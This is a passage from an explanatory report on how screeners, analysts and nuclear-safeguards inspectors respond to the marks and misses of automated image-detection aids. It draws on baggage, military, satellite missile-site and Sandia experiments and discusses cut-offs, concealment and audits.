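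Recognition of guns and knives is at an earlier stage. CASRA's *News & Newsletter* reported in 2022 that airports could add commercial recognition software to existing X-ray and CT machines. Combined with explosives detection, the software might eventually allow some cabin bags to pass without human inspection. a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening* quotes a supplier describing a system in which operators see only the bags that the software has flagged. The article also mentions work towards a further European standard for cabin baggage. A supplier's description is weak evidence of what regulators have approved or how many airports use the system.

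If screeners saw only the bags that software flagged, they could not catch bombs in the bags it cleared. In Huegli and colleagues' 2025 experiment, screeners using the software detected more bombs than it marked, by at least 15 percentage points. Before allowing software to clear bags, a regulator would therefore need to compare the software's miss rate with that of screeners and software together, for guns and knives as well as explosives.

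## Experiments with aids for military, satellite and nuclear-safeguards imagery

In the baggage experiments, marks on suspected explosives made screeners more likely to miss a knife elsewhere in the bag. Military researchers had seen a similar effect around 2000 in experiments with displays that point soldiers and pilots towards targets.

### Cues that draw attention from other targets

In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) asked 16 military personnel to fly a simulated unmanned aircraft and look for camouflaged targets in the terrain. The display cued some of the targets, and the cues were either always right or right 75% of the time. The cues helped participants detect expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both the benefit and the harm were smaller when the cues were less reliable. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design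 of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) calls the harmful effect attentional tunnelling.

In an earlier experiment of this kind, the unexpected target was sometimes a nuclear device, and the researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else. Participants still detected expected targets more often than unexpected ones, and the cues drew their attention away from the unexpected ones.

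This kind of miss is harder to excuse than missing a target the aid was built to mark. If an aid usually marks tanks, the absence of a mark is evidence that there is no tank, so it makes sense to search less for one. But the absence of a mark is not evidence about nuclear devices, so someone with enough time should search for them just as carefully with the cues as without them.

People have done better when a head-mounted display showed the cue over the scene than when they had to look down at a separate screen. However, the overlay can make small unmarked targets harder to see.

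### A search for missile sites in China

A pilot with a cueing display can still see the rest of the scene, but when a person searches satellite imagery of a large region, an aid can determine the few places they look at.

Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, tested this on about 94,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China, roughly the size of Portugal. A typical site has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command post. An open-source list included 14 sites in the area, and the searchers found two more.

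Three students searched all the imagery without an aid. For the aided search, the researchers trained a neural network on 94 Chinese sites outside the search area, shifting and rotating each image to produce thousands of variants. The network scored small overlapping squares of the imagery, and a second program grouped neighbouring detections into 2,079 candidate sites. Six other people then accepted or rejected the candidates one at a time. Four were novices, and Marcum and colleagues class the other two as experts.

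| | Unaided | Aided novices | Aided experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchers | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Average time | 60 hours | 42 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Sites found by each, of 16 | 12 to 15 | 11 to 15 | 15 |
| Average share found | 85% | 86% | 94% |
| False reports, all searchers | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The novices found about as many sites as the unaided students in about an eightieth of the time, after a small adjustment for imagery that the network did not process. These times exclude the computer's work, which took about 23 hours to train the network and 13 hours to score the imagery. But the computer can run unattended, and the network needs training only once for each type of target.

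Nobody searched the area both with and without the aid, so differences between people could have affected the result. The unaided students had 500 to 900 hours of experience with such imagery and the novices who used the aid had none, which probably made the aid look less helpful than it was. Davis was one of the two experts and had prepared the instructions for the other searchers.

All six aided searchers missed one site that all three unaided students found. The network had detected it with a confidence of 99.999%, but in only one square. The grouping program discarded isolated detections, so the aided searchers never saw the site. Keeping these detections would have added little work, because a person working at the novices' pace could have checked all of the network's roughly 9,300 detections separately in about three hours.

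Real sites made up about 7 in 1,000 of the candidates, close to the prevalence of cancer in American breast screening. The novices spent little more than a second on each candidate, yet they accepted 92% of the real sites they saw and only three of more than 8,000 false candidates. A ring of launch pads is probably much easier to recognise than a faint cancer. The program also showed the highest-scoring candidates in each part of the area first, so the novices may have seen most of the real sites while they were still alert.

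The experiment did not test how marks affect people who still have to search the whole image. Its targets were also of a familiar type with a distinctive layout. The researchers left sites wider than about 250 metres out of the training data because such sites did not fit in the network's input, so the network might do worse on them. If everyone overlooked a site that was also absent from the open-source list, the researchers would not have counted it as a miss.

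In a follow-up, *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) used neural networks to detect the separate parts of a site and combined the detections. This could help with sites whose overall layout varies, but they tested the software without human searchers.

### Sandia's experiments with simulated aids

Most research in this field on how people respond to an aid's mistakes comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. Its researchers study aids for international nuclear safeguards, the monitoring and inspections that check whether countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues explain in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools* that analysts and inspectors can no longer review all the relevant data without algorithms. The same team's *Not All Errors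 Are Created Equal* (2021) mentions reviewing surveillance recordings and open-source information as possible uses.

Matzen and colleagues ran five online experiments in which people searched for a letter T among Ls on a cloudy grey background. Each person judged 120 images of ten letters, and 60% of the images contained a T. In the experiment without an aid, 37 people found about 74% of the targets. In the other experiments, a blue box surrounded the letter that a simulated aid had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers told people that the boxes could be wrong, but gave them no feedback on their answers.

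In the second experiment, 208 people used aids that were right on 50% to 95% of the images. A third of the aids' errors were boxes on images without a target, a third were missing boxes, and a third were boxes around an L when the T was elsewhere. The table compares people's overall accuracy with the score they would have got by answering "target" whenever they saw a box.

| Accuracy of the aid | People using it | Following every box (calculated) |
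|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87% | 67% |
| 60% | 88% | 73% |
| 70% | 91% | 80% |
| 80% | 93% | 87% |
| 90% | 96% | 93% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

People using any of the aids did better than the unaided group, whose accuracy was 80%. Even the aid that was right only half the time helped, because its boxes showed people where to look. About 44% of the boxes contained a T, while only 6% of letters picked at random were Ts.

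With the best aid, people scored no higher than they would have by following the boxes without looking at the letters, so their high overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well they searched. Their detection of unmarked targets is a better one. They found 66% of these with the 70% aid, 67% with the 80% aid and 52% with the 90% aid, all below the unaided rate of 74%. Chance could explain the drops with the 70% and 80% aids, but probably not the drop with the 90% aid.

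Some loss was reasonable because, with the 90% aid, only 1 in 12 images without a box contained a target, compared with 6 in 10 images overall. By the earlier formulas, an ideal user with the unaided group's d′ would have found only about a fifth of these targets. But that calculation treats the whole image as one uncertain impression. A T is easy to recognise once a person looks straight at it, so a few more seconds of looking might still have been worthwhile.

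Correct marks raised the hit rate more than missing marks lowered it. By the break-even formula, the 90% aid had to mark just under half the targets to raise the hit rate, and it marked 89%. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues therefore advise developers to release a good aid earlier instead of pursuing small improvements. But an aid might need to perform better when targets are rare, because people may then miss more of the unmarked ones.

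### Whether better aids make people careless

Gastelum and colleagues also conclude that people notice fewer of an aid's errors as the aid improves. In the second experiment, people were more likely to accept a false mark from the 95% aid than from the 50% aid, even though they only had to look at the letter in the box to check it. However, each person saw only two such marks from the 95% aid.

Later results do not consistently support this conclusion. In the fourth and fifth experiments, the aid's accuracy had no reliable effect on how many unmarked targets people found. People were better at rejecting false marks from the 90% aid than from one of the less accurate aids. Matzen and colleagues suggest that a change in participants may explain the different results. The second experiment used workers with a "master" qualification, which Amazon's online labour marketplace gives to people with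 a record of good work. The later experiments needed more people than this group could supply, so other workers could also take part.

The unaided group did not need the master qualification either, so the people in the second experiment were probably more diligent than the unaided group. If so, comparing the two groups understates how much the missing marks reduced detection in the second experiment.

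The third, fourth and fifth experiments probably have the opposite bias and exaggerate the aid's harm. People in them found only 19% to 51% of the unmarked targets, but the researchers excluded anyone whose overall accuracy was below 60%. That rule removed people who guessed without an aid, while someone who followed every box without searching could easily pass. Together with checks for inattention, it excluded 36% of the unaided group but only about 13% of people in the later experiments.

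The responses to false marks suggest that many of the remaining people were not searching. In most groups in the fourth and fifth experiments, scores on false marks were almost as spread out as they could be, so most people must have either rejected nearly all the false marks or accepted nearly all of them. On average, people rejected about half. If half the participants only followed the marks and the other half searched as well as the unaided group, they would find an average of 37% of the unmarked targets, compared with the actual average of 33%.

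The large loss in these experiments could therefore come mostly from people who did not search at all, with little change among those who did. An analyst who cares about the result may be much less affected. Matzen and colleagues consider their participants' low motivation a major limitation, since the work paid $2 and mistakes had no consequences.

### Instructions to look for mistakes

The fourth and fifth experiments tested whether instructions could help people notice the aid's errors. Everyone used an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The instructions in the fourth experiment said which images mattered most, and those in the fifth also warned about particular kinds of error. The table averages the results across the three accuracy levels.

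| Instruction | False marks rejected | Unmarked targets found |
|---|---|---|
| All images matter | 43% | 26% |
| Images with a target matter most | 49% | 31% |
| Images without a target matter most | 57% | 42% |
| Watch for any error by the aid | 59% | 37% |
| Watch for false marks | 47% | 29% |
| Watch for missed targets | 43% | 31% |

Oddly, people found the most unmarked targets when the instructions emphasised images without a target. They found significantly more than the group who read that all images mattered, but not significantly more than the group whose instructions emphasised images with a target. Matzen and colleagues think this was because an image without a box looked like the kind the instructions emphasised, so people checked it more carefully. People did spend longer on images without a box.

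A general warning to watch for errors also helped. People rejected more false marks and found more unmarked targets than after a general request to judge every image correctly. But a specific warning about missed targets did not help people find them. Kunar and Watson's warnings about boxes on mammograms had also failed to help volunteers find unboxed cancers, although those warnings concerned the boxes themselves.

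The groups that rejected more false marks generally also found more unmarked targets. The more successful instructions may have worked mainly by persuading some people to start checking the images, which would explain both results. If so, the instructions might help professionals less, who presumably check already but can still overlook something.

### Experts and novices looking for cooling towers

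The Sandia team used photographs of real structures to test something closer to safeguards work. People searched among smokestacks, windmills and plumes of steam for the curved cooling towers found at many power stations. The aid was right 80% of the time. Gastelum and colleagues compared online workers with a few nuclear fuel specialists from Sandia.

The novices gained more than the experts from correct marks, but they were more likely to misjudge an image when the aid was wrong than when they had no aid. The experts benefited from correct output and did no worse when it was wrong. They benefited even when the aid correctly marked nothing, perhaps because this confirmed that an unusual structure was not a cooling tower.

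Specialists and novices probably responded differently to false marks because a specialist can see that the box contains a smokestack, while a novice who is unsure what a cooling tower looks like has a reason to defer to the aid. Experience also protected radiologists from wrong suggestions, to varying degrees.

The study is weaker evidence that experts are unaffected when an algorithm fails to mark a target. It included so few experts that it could easily have missed a modest loss in their performance. They were also colleagues of the researchers, so they may have tried harder than online workers. A cooling tower is also large and familiar to a nuclear specialist. Gastelum and colleagues warn that an expert who has to assess unfamiliar equipment may respond more like a novice. They recommend different aids for people with different levels of experience.

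### Whether to tune aids towards false marks

Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to lower an aid's cut-off and accept more false marks, because people found it easier to reject a false mark than to find an unmarked target. They add that a missed target is the more serious error in safeguards, and that an analyst who sees a doubtful mark can ask a colleague. They do not recommend so many false marks that users start to ignore all marks.

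Matzen and colleagues' third experiment offers some further support. With an aid that was right 90% of the time, people rejected 89% of the false marks when two-thirds of the aid's errors were false marks, but only 50% when one-third were. They also found more of the unmarked targets when the aid made more false marks (44% compared with 26%), though this difference was not statistically significant. Frequent false marks may have reminded people that the aid could be wrong, but the pattern did not appear with aids that were right 70% or 80% of the time.

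The missile-site search is better evidence for a low cut-off because people there rejected more than a hundred false candidates for every real site, quickly and almost without error. A low cut-off also matters more in that kind of search because nobody looks at the places the aid has not marked, so any site it fails to mark is missed. People searching Matzen and colleagues' images could still find an unmarked target.

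The main objection is that false marks were unusually easy to dismiss in these experiments. In the letter search, people only had to check whether one line was centred on another. A real aid's false marks are usually harder to rule out, and an analyst may need older images or a second opinion to do so. Even with letters, many people accepted false marks, as did the novices who looked for cooling towers.

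Participants in the letter experiments also saw few false marks, never more than 40 each, and at least 44% of the boxes in every condition of the second experiment contained a target. If 1 in 1,000 images had contained a target, only about 1 in 100 of the 90% aid's boxes would have marked one. The ratio was even worse for American radiologists using early CAD, which by Lehman and colleagues' arithmetic made thousands of false marks for each extra cancer found. With so many false marks, users might start to dismiss the correct ones too, as airport screeners did.

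The best cut-off therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to dismiss a false mark. In an invented example, an aid examines 100,000 image tiles that contain ten targets. With a strict cut-off, it marks eight targets and 100 harmless tiles. With a lax one, it marks nine targets and 2,000 harmless tiles. An analyst who needed one second to dismiss each false mark could clear the additional 1,900 in about half an hour, which would be well worth it if the extra target were a hidden missile site. At ten minutes each, they would take more than 300 hours, or about eight working weeks.

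Gastelum and colleagues see asking a coworker as a safeguard against false marks, but this would add to that time. Their advice is therefore most convincing for targets that people can recognise at a glance. Matzen and colleagues are more cautious in their later paper, saying that the right balance between misses and false alarms probably differs between tasks.

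## What carries over to the search for signs of weapons programs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its staff review video from cameras inside nuclear plants, study satellite images and read large amounts of published information. Algorithms now help with some of this work. The findings from mammography and baggage screening are relevant to the agency if its staff respond to an algorithm's marks as radiologists and screeners do.

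### What inspectors use and what they plan

Automated review is most advanced for video. Cameras record what happens in a plant between inspections, and inspectors later check the footage against the operator's declarations. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, reports that the agency had authorised deep-learning software for this review at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency says the software has substantially reduced review time but gives no miss rate.

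Inspectors at Euratom, which applies nuclear safeguards within the European Union, are introducing a similar tool there. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports in *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) that the tool can cut the number of events needing focused manual review from 700 in six months to 11. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues explain in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (2026) that the developers train a separate model for each camera and area of interest because objects and activities differ greatly between plants.

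The Joint Research Centre says that the tool still spots everything that matters, but this is hard to prove. If a tool caught all 11 relevant events in a trial, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 76%, with 95% confidence. It would have to catch about 300 in a row to show that its sensitivity was above 99%. Each camera has its own model, so good results from one are only limited evidence about another. Inspectors can compare the tool's output with the operator's declarations, so they should notice if it misses a declared transfer. But if it missed a transfer that the operator had concealed, only a seal or a radiation monitor could alert them.

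There is less evidence of automated detection in satellite images. The IAEA describes streaming images online and using radar satellites and satellites that revisit a place often, but does not mention software that marks suspicious sites. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a report from the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, states that AI already helps the agency analyse large datasets, including satellite imagery, but this could mean sorting images rather than finding sites in them. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop*, which summarises a meeting with 30 outside experts in January 2025, advises the agency to develop its own benchmarks for satellite imagery and concludes that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

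The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) announces an initiative called SGAi to identify uses for AI and deploy it. The agency is also seeking outside support to better detect changes in large volumes of data and to analyse satellite radar and thermal images.

The Pentagon started Project Maven to detect objects such as vehicles and buildings automatically in military imagery. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US military and intelligence services, took over much of the project in 2023. Detecting such objects is closer to the search for missile sites in China than to recognising a concealed weapons program.

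### A million tiles and 20 sites

Suppose an agency has a million image tiles to search, 20 of which contain a site of interest. An aid marks 95% of the sites and 1% of the other tiles, and analysts look only at the marked tiles.

| | Site | No site |
|---|---|---|
| Marked, so an analyst looks | 19 | about 10,000 |
| Unmarked, so nobody looks | 1 | about 990,000 |

Only about one marked tile in 530 contains a site, and the analysts still have to recognise it. The novices who used an aid in the Chinese search accepted 92% of the real sites they saw. At that rate, analysts would report 17 or 18 of the 20 sites. If they dismissed half the correct marks, as airport screeners did with bare explosives, they would report nine or ten. They would then miss many more sites through their own mistakes than the one the aid failed to mark.

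The aid's misses are harder to correct than an analyst's, though. An analyst who dismisses a site today may recognise it in next month's image, but nobody looks at the 990,000 unmarked tiles. If the aid misses a site, the organisation will miss it too unless other information leads someone there. The same software may also miss the site in every new image, for the same reason.

In mammography, by contrast, at least one radiologist usually reads every image and can still find a cancer that the software did not mark. In the tile search, analysts find none of the unmarked sites, so the overall hit rate cannot exceed 95%, however good the analysts are. The closest medical parallel is triage in which no human reads the low-scoring mammograms.

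Whether the agency should accept this depends on what it would do without the aid. At five seconds a tile, one analyst would need about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, to view every tile, but only 14 hours to view the marked ones. If the agency could never spare 35 weeks, most of the region would otherwise go unsearched, so finding 17 sites is a large gain. If analysts already search the whole region and find 85% of the sites, as the unaided students did in China, the aid raises detection only to 87%, and its main benefit is the time it saves.

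A lower cut-off would reduce the aid's misses. According to Gastelum and colleagues, the IAEA's safeguards department has said it has "zero tolerance for false negatives" in some machine-learning tools. The aid in this example has a very good d′ of about 4, but its false marks still increase steeply as the miss rate approaches zero.

| Sites marked | Other tiles marked | False marks | Time to check them at five seconds each |
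|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 10,000 | 14 hours |
| 99% | 5% | 50,000 | 69 hours |
| 99.9% | 19% | 189,000 | 263 hours |

These figures assume the aid's scores follow the usual bell curves. But a few well-hidden sites could score no higher than empty desert, and the aid would then have to mark every tile to be sure of including them.

### How the search differs from screening

The table gives the likely effect of seven differences between searching for weapons sites and screening mammograms or bags.

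| Feature | Likely effect, compared with screening | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | More misses in wide searches, fewer at known sites | Experiments, but few below 1% |
| Disputed appearance | More deference to the aid | Experiments with novices; inference for analysts |
| Truth seldom learned | Smaller shift due to rarity, but poorer judgement of the aid | Experiments for the shift; inference for the rest |
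| More time per case | Slightly fewer misses | Inference; longer searches helped little in experiments |
| Costs of errors | Leniency at first, strictness before a public conclusion | Inference from theory |
| Later review | Fewer false alarms, little change in misses | Inference |
| An opponent who hides | More unmarked targets | Inference |

Even among the marked tiles in the example, the prevalence of sites is 0.19%, about a third of the prevalence of cancer in American screening. Rarity should affect analysts much less when they watch a known site such as Yongbyon, where they have good reason to expect new construction. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that builders began a further extension to a uranium enrichment plant there in mid-September 2026 and had completed the outside by late October.

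The IAEA director general's phrase "externally complete" also illustrates the problem of appearance. A satellite image can show that a building has walls and a roof, but not what equipment is inside. When targets are hard to recognise, even specialists may defer to an aid, as the novices did in Sandia's cooling-tower experiment.

Analysts may wait years to learn whether they were right. IAEA inspectors have had no access to North Korea since 2009, according to The Korea Times. *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency "cannot verify whether Iran has suspended all enrichment-related activities" because inspectors have not had access to the facilities bombed in June 2025. In laboratory experiments, rarity shifted people's criterion much less when they received no feedback, so it may affect analysts less than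 it affected many volunteers. But analysts also have little chance to learn how far to trust an aid. Developers have a similar problem because they can measure an aid's sensitivity only on known sites. Undiscovered sites are probably harder to detect, so an aid that marks 95% of known sites may mark a far smaller share of undiscovered ones.

Analysts can often study an image for longer than a screener can study a bag, but extra time alone may not stop them from missing rare targets, since making volunteers search longer mostly failed to prevent such misses. Analysts may also lose much of that extra time if agencies use aids to review more imagery with the same staff.

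A missed site could allow a country to build a weapon, and a false accusation could cause a diplomatic crisis and damage the agency's credibility. But a false mark does little harm if it only leads an analyst to ask for another image. The formula for β* therefore implies that analysts should need little evidence to investigate a mark and much more to draw a conclusion from it. An analyst who applies the stricter standard when deciding whether to investigate will dismiss correct marks.

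IAEA analysts also compare images with inspection results, trade information and countries' declarations. This gives them many chances to discard a false mark but few to find a site that nobody noticed, unless other evidence leads them to re-examine the images, such as traces of undeclared nuclear work in environmental samples collected by inspectors. Analysts who know that colleagues will check their results could also be less careful, as volunteers in Du-Crow and colleagues' experiment seem to have been when they expected to see marks later.

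A government might disguise a weapons site to avoid detection by the software, which a tumour cannot do. It could put equipment underground, make the site look like an ordinary factory or build decoys that produce false marks. Suppose that concealment reduces an aid's sensitivity from 95% to 50%, while the aid still marks 1% of tiles without a site. The absence of a mark would then only halve the odds of a site, instead of dividing them by 20, and analysts who did not know about the concealment would trust unmarked tiles far too much. Baggage screening is a better comparison here than mammography, because smugglers also hide things from screeners. Both the IAEA workshop and *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* also warn that someone might use AI to fake evidence, and the Oak Ridge report specifically mentions manipulated satellite images. These warnings do not describe actual cases.

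### The case for and against transfer

The best argument that the findings carry over is that the same patterns appear in many kinds of search. People became less willing to report a target when targets were rare, whether they were looking for letters, tools or cancers, and the shift was no smaller in professionals. Military personnel in Yeh and Wickens's simulated flights overlooked unexpected targets when cues pointed elsewhere. The arithmetic of rare targets is also the same whatever people are searching for.

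The case against transfer is that analysts do a different kind of work. A screener judges a bag once, but an analyst may follow the same site for years. If each look had a 70% chance of revealing a target and the chances were independent, three looks would reveal it 97% of the time. Repeated looks would help much less if the target were well disguised, because the same disguise would work each time. Analysts also combine images with other evidence, while most experiments asked for a yes or no about a single picture. The experiments most like this work, at Sandia, relied mainly on online workers and included only a few nuclear specialists.

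Dismissal of correct marks seems likely to carry over to analysts, because it occurred among both radiologists and airport screeners, who also saw mostly false marks. It is much harder to predict how many more unmarked targets analysts would miss. That effect can occur only if someone looks at the unmarked image, and its size varied widely even among studies of radiologists.

### Signs with peaceful explanations

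The comparison with screening is weakest for chemical and biological programs, because an image of a building seldom reveals its purpose. A pesticide factory uses much of the same equipment as a chemical weapons factory, and a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine could also grow them for a weapon. Such equipment is called dual-use. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons partly by purpose, since it permits toxic chemicals for peaceful uses in types and quantities that suit those uses.

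In a hypothetical country with 1,000 pharmaceutical plants, one secretly makes a biological weapon. An aid that recognised pharmaceutical plants perfectly would mark all 1,000. Its sensitivity to the weapons plant would be 100%, but its marks would not help distinguish that plant from the others, because each marked plant would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the weapons plant.

Finding more signs can make an assessment worse if analysts misunderstand what the signs mean. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American analysts treated a type of tanker truck in satellite images as a sign of chemical weapons at a site. Such trucks also have ordinary uses, including firefighting, and search teams found no stockpiles of chemical weapons after the invasion. An algorithm that marked every such truck would have given the analysts more apparent evidence for the same mistaken conclusion.

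Doctors can settle a doubtful mammogram with a biopsy, and airport staff can open a bag. Nuclear inspectors can sometimes visit a site and take samples, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. An analyst who receives a high suspicion score for a laboratory may therefore have no practical way to check it. The closest medical evidence is Dratsch's experiment, in which radiologists often accepted a wrong category that gave them no spot to examine. Research on where people look is much less useful here, because everyone may already agree on which building to examine.

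### Remedies borrowed from screening

An agency could copy threat image projection by adding artificial sites to the images its analysts examine. Safeguards organisations already test laboratories and software in related ways. The IAEA runs regular comparison exercises for the laboratories that analyse its samples. In the United States, *Field Test of a Machine Learning Technique for Safeguards Assessment* (Branney, Muhammad and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier test in which researchers inserted artificial signs of diversion into made-up data from more than 50 sensors. The algorithms classified over 99% of cases correctly, but the researchers had also written the rules that defined diversion, so the algorithms may have learned only those rules. Neither exercise tests how an analyst responds to an aid.

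Adding artificial sites to the analysts' imagery before the aid runs would test the whole system, including the aid's misses. Adding them afterwards, some with marks and some without, would show whether analysts dismiss correct marks or overlook unmarked sites. In the million-tile search, adding 100 artificial sites before the aid ran would raise the prevalence among marked tiles from 0.19% to about 1.1%. Sites would then seem less rare, but still be rare enough for analysts to miss many.

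Realistic artificial sites would be difficult to make. An analyst might notice that no road leads to a new building, or that last month's image shows no sign of its construction. Airport screeners needed more than 300 artificial threats each for a fair individual score, so an agency would probably have to score analysts as a team. The tests would also cover only the kinds of site that someone had thought to imitate. The software would have to identify each artificial site as soon as an analyst reported it, to keep it out of real assessments.

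Analysts could also search some images before they see the aid's marks. Nobody could do this for a million tiles, but it is practical for known sites and a few important areas. It would give analysts a chance to notice things the aid was not built to mark, if they did not rush the first look. It could also help an agency estimate how many sites it had missed. Suppose that analysts working alone find 12 sites, an aided search of the same area finds 15, and 10 sites appear on both lists. If the two searches miss sites independently, the best estimate of the total is 12 × 15 / 10, or 18. Together they have found 17, which suggests that one remains. The estimate would be too low if both searches tended to miss the same well-hidden sites.

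The agency could also audit tiles that the aid left unmarked, but random checks work badly when targets are so rare. A sample of 10,000 of the 990,000 unmarked tiles would have only a 1% chance of including the missed site. If auditors found nothing in that sample, the aid could still have missed nearly 300 sites. Even if the aid had missed ten sites, auditors would need to examine about 256,000 tiles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

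Audits should therefore concentrate on the unmarked tiles most likely to contain a site. Some will have scores just below the cut-off. Others will contain detections that a later step discarded, as happened with the site in China that every aided searcher missed. Scores won't help auditors find a site that the aid does not recognise, so they also need other leads, such as trade records or tips.

Random audits are much more practical for surveillance video. If Euratom's tool selects 11 of 700 events, inspectors can still review the other 689 for a few cameras, since they used to review all 700. Choosing the cameras at random and keeping the choice secret would also make it harder for a plant operator to exploit the tool's weaknesses.
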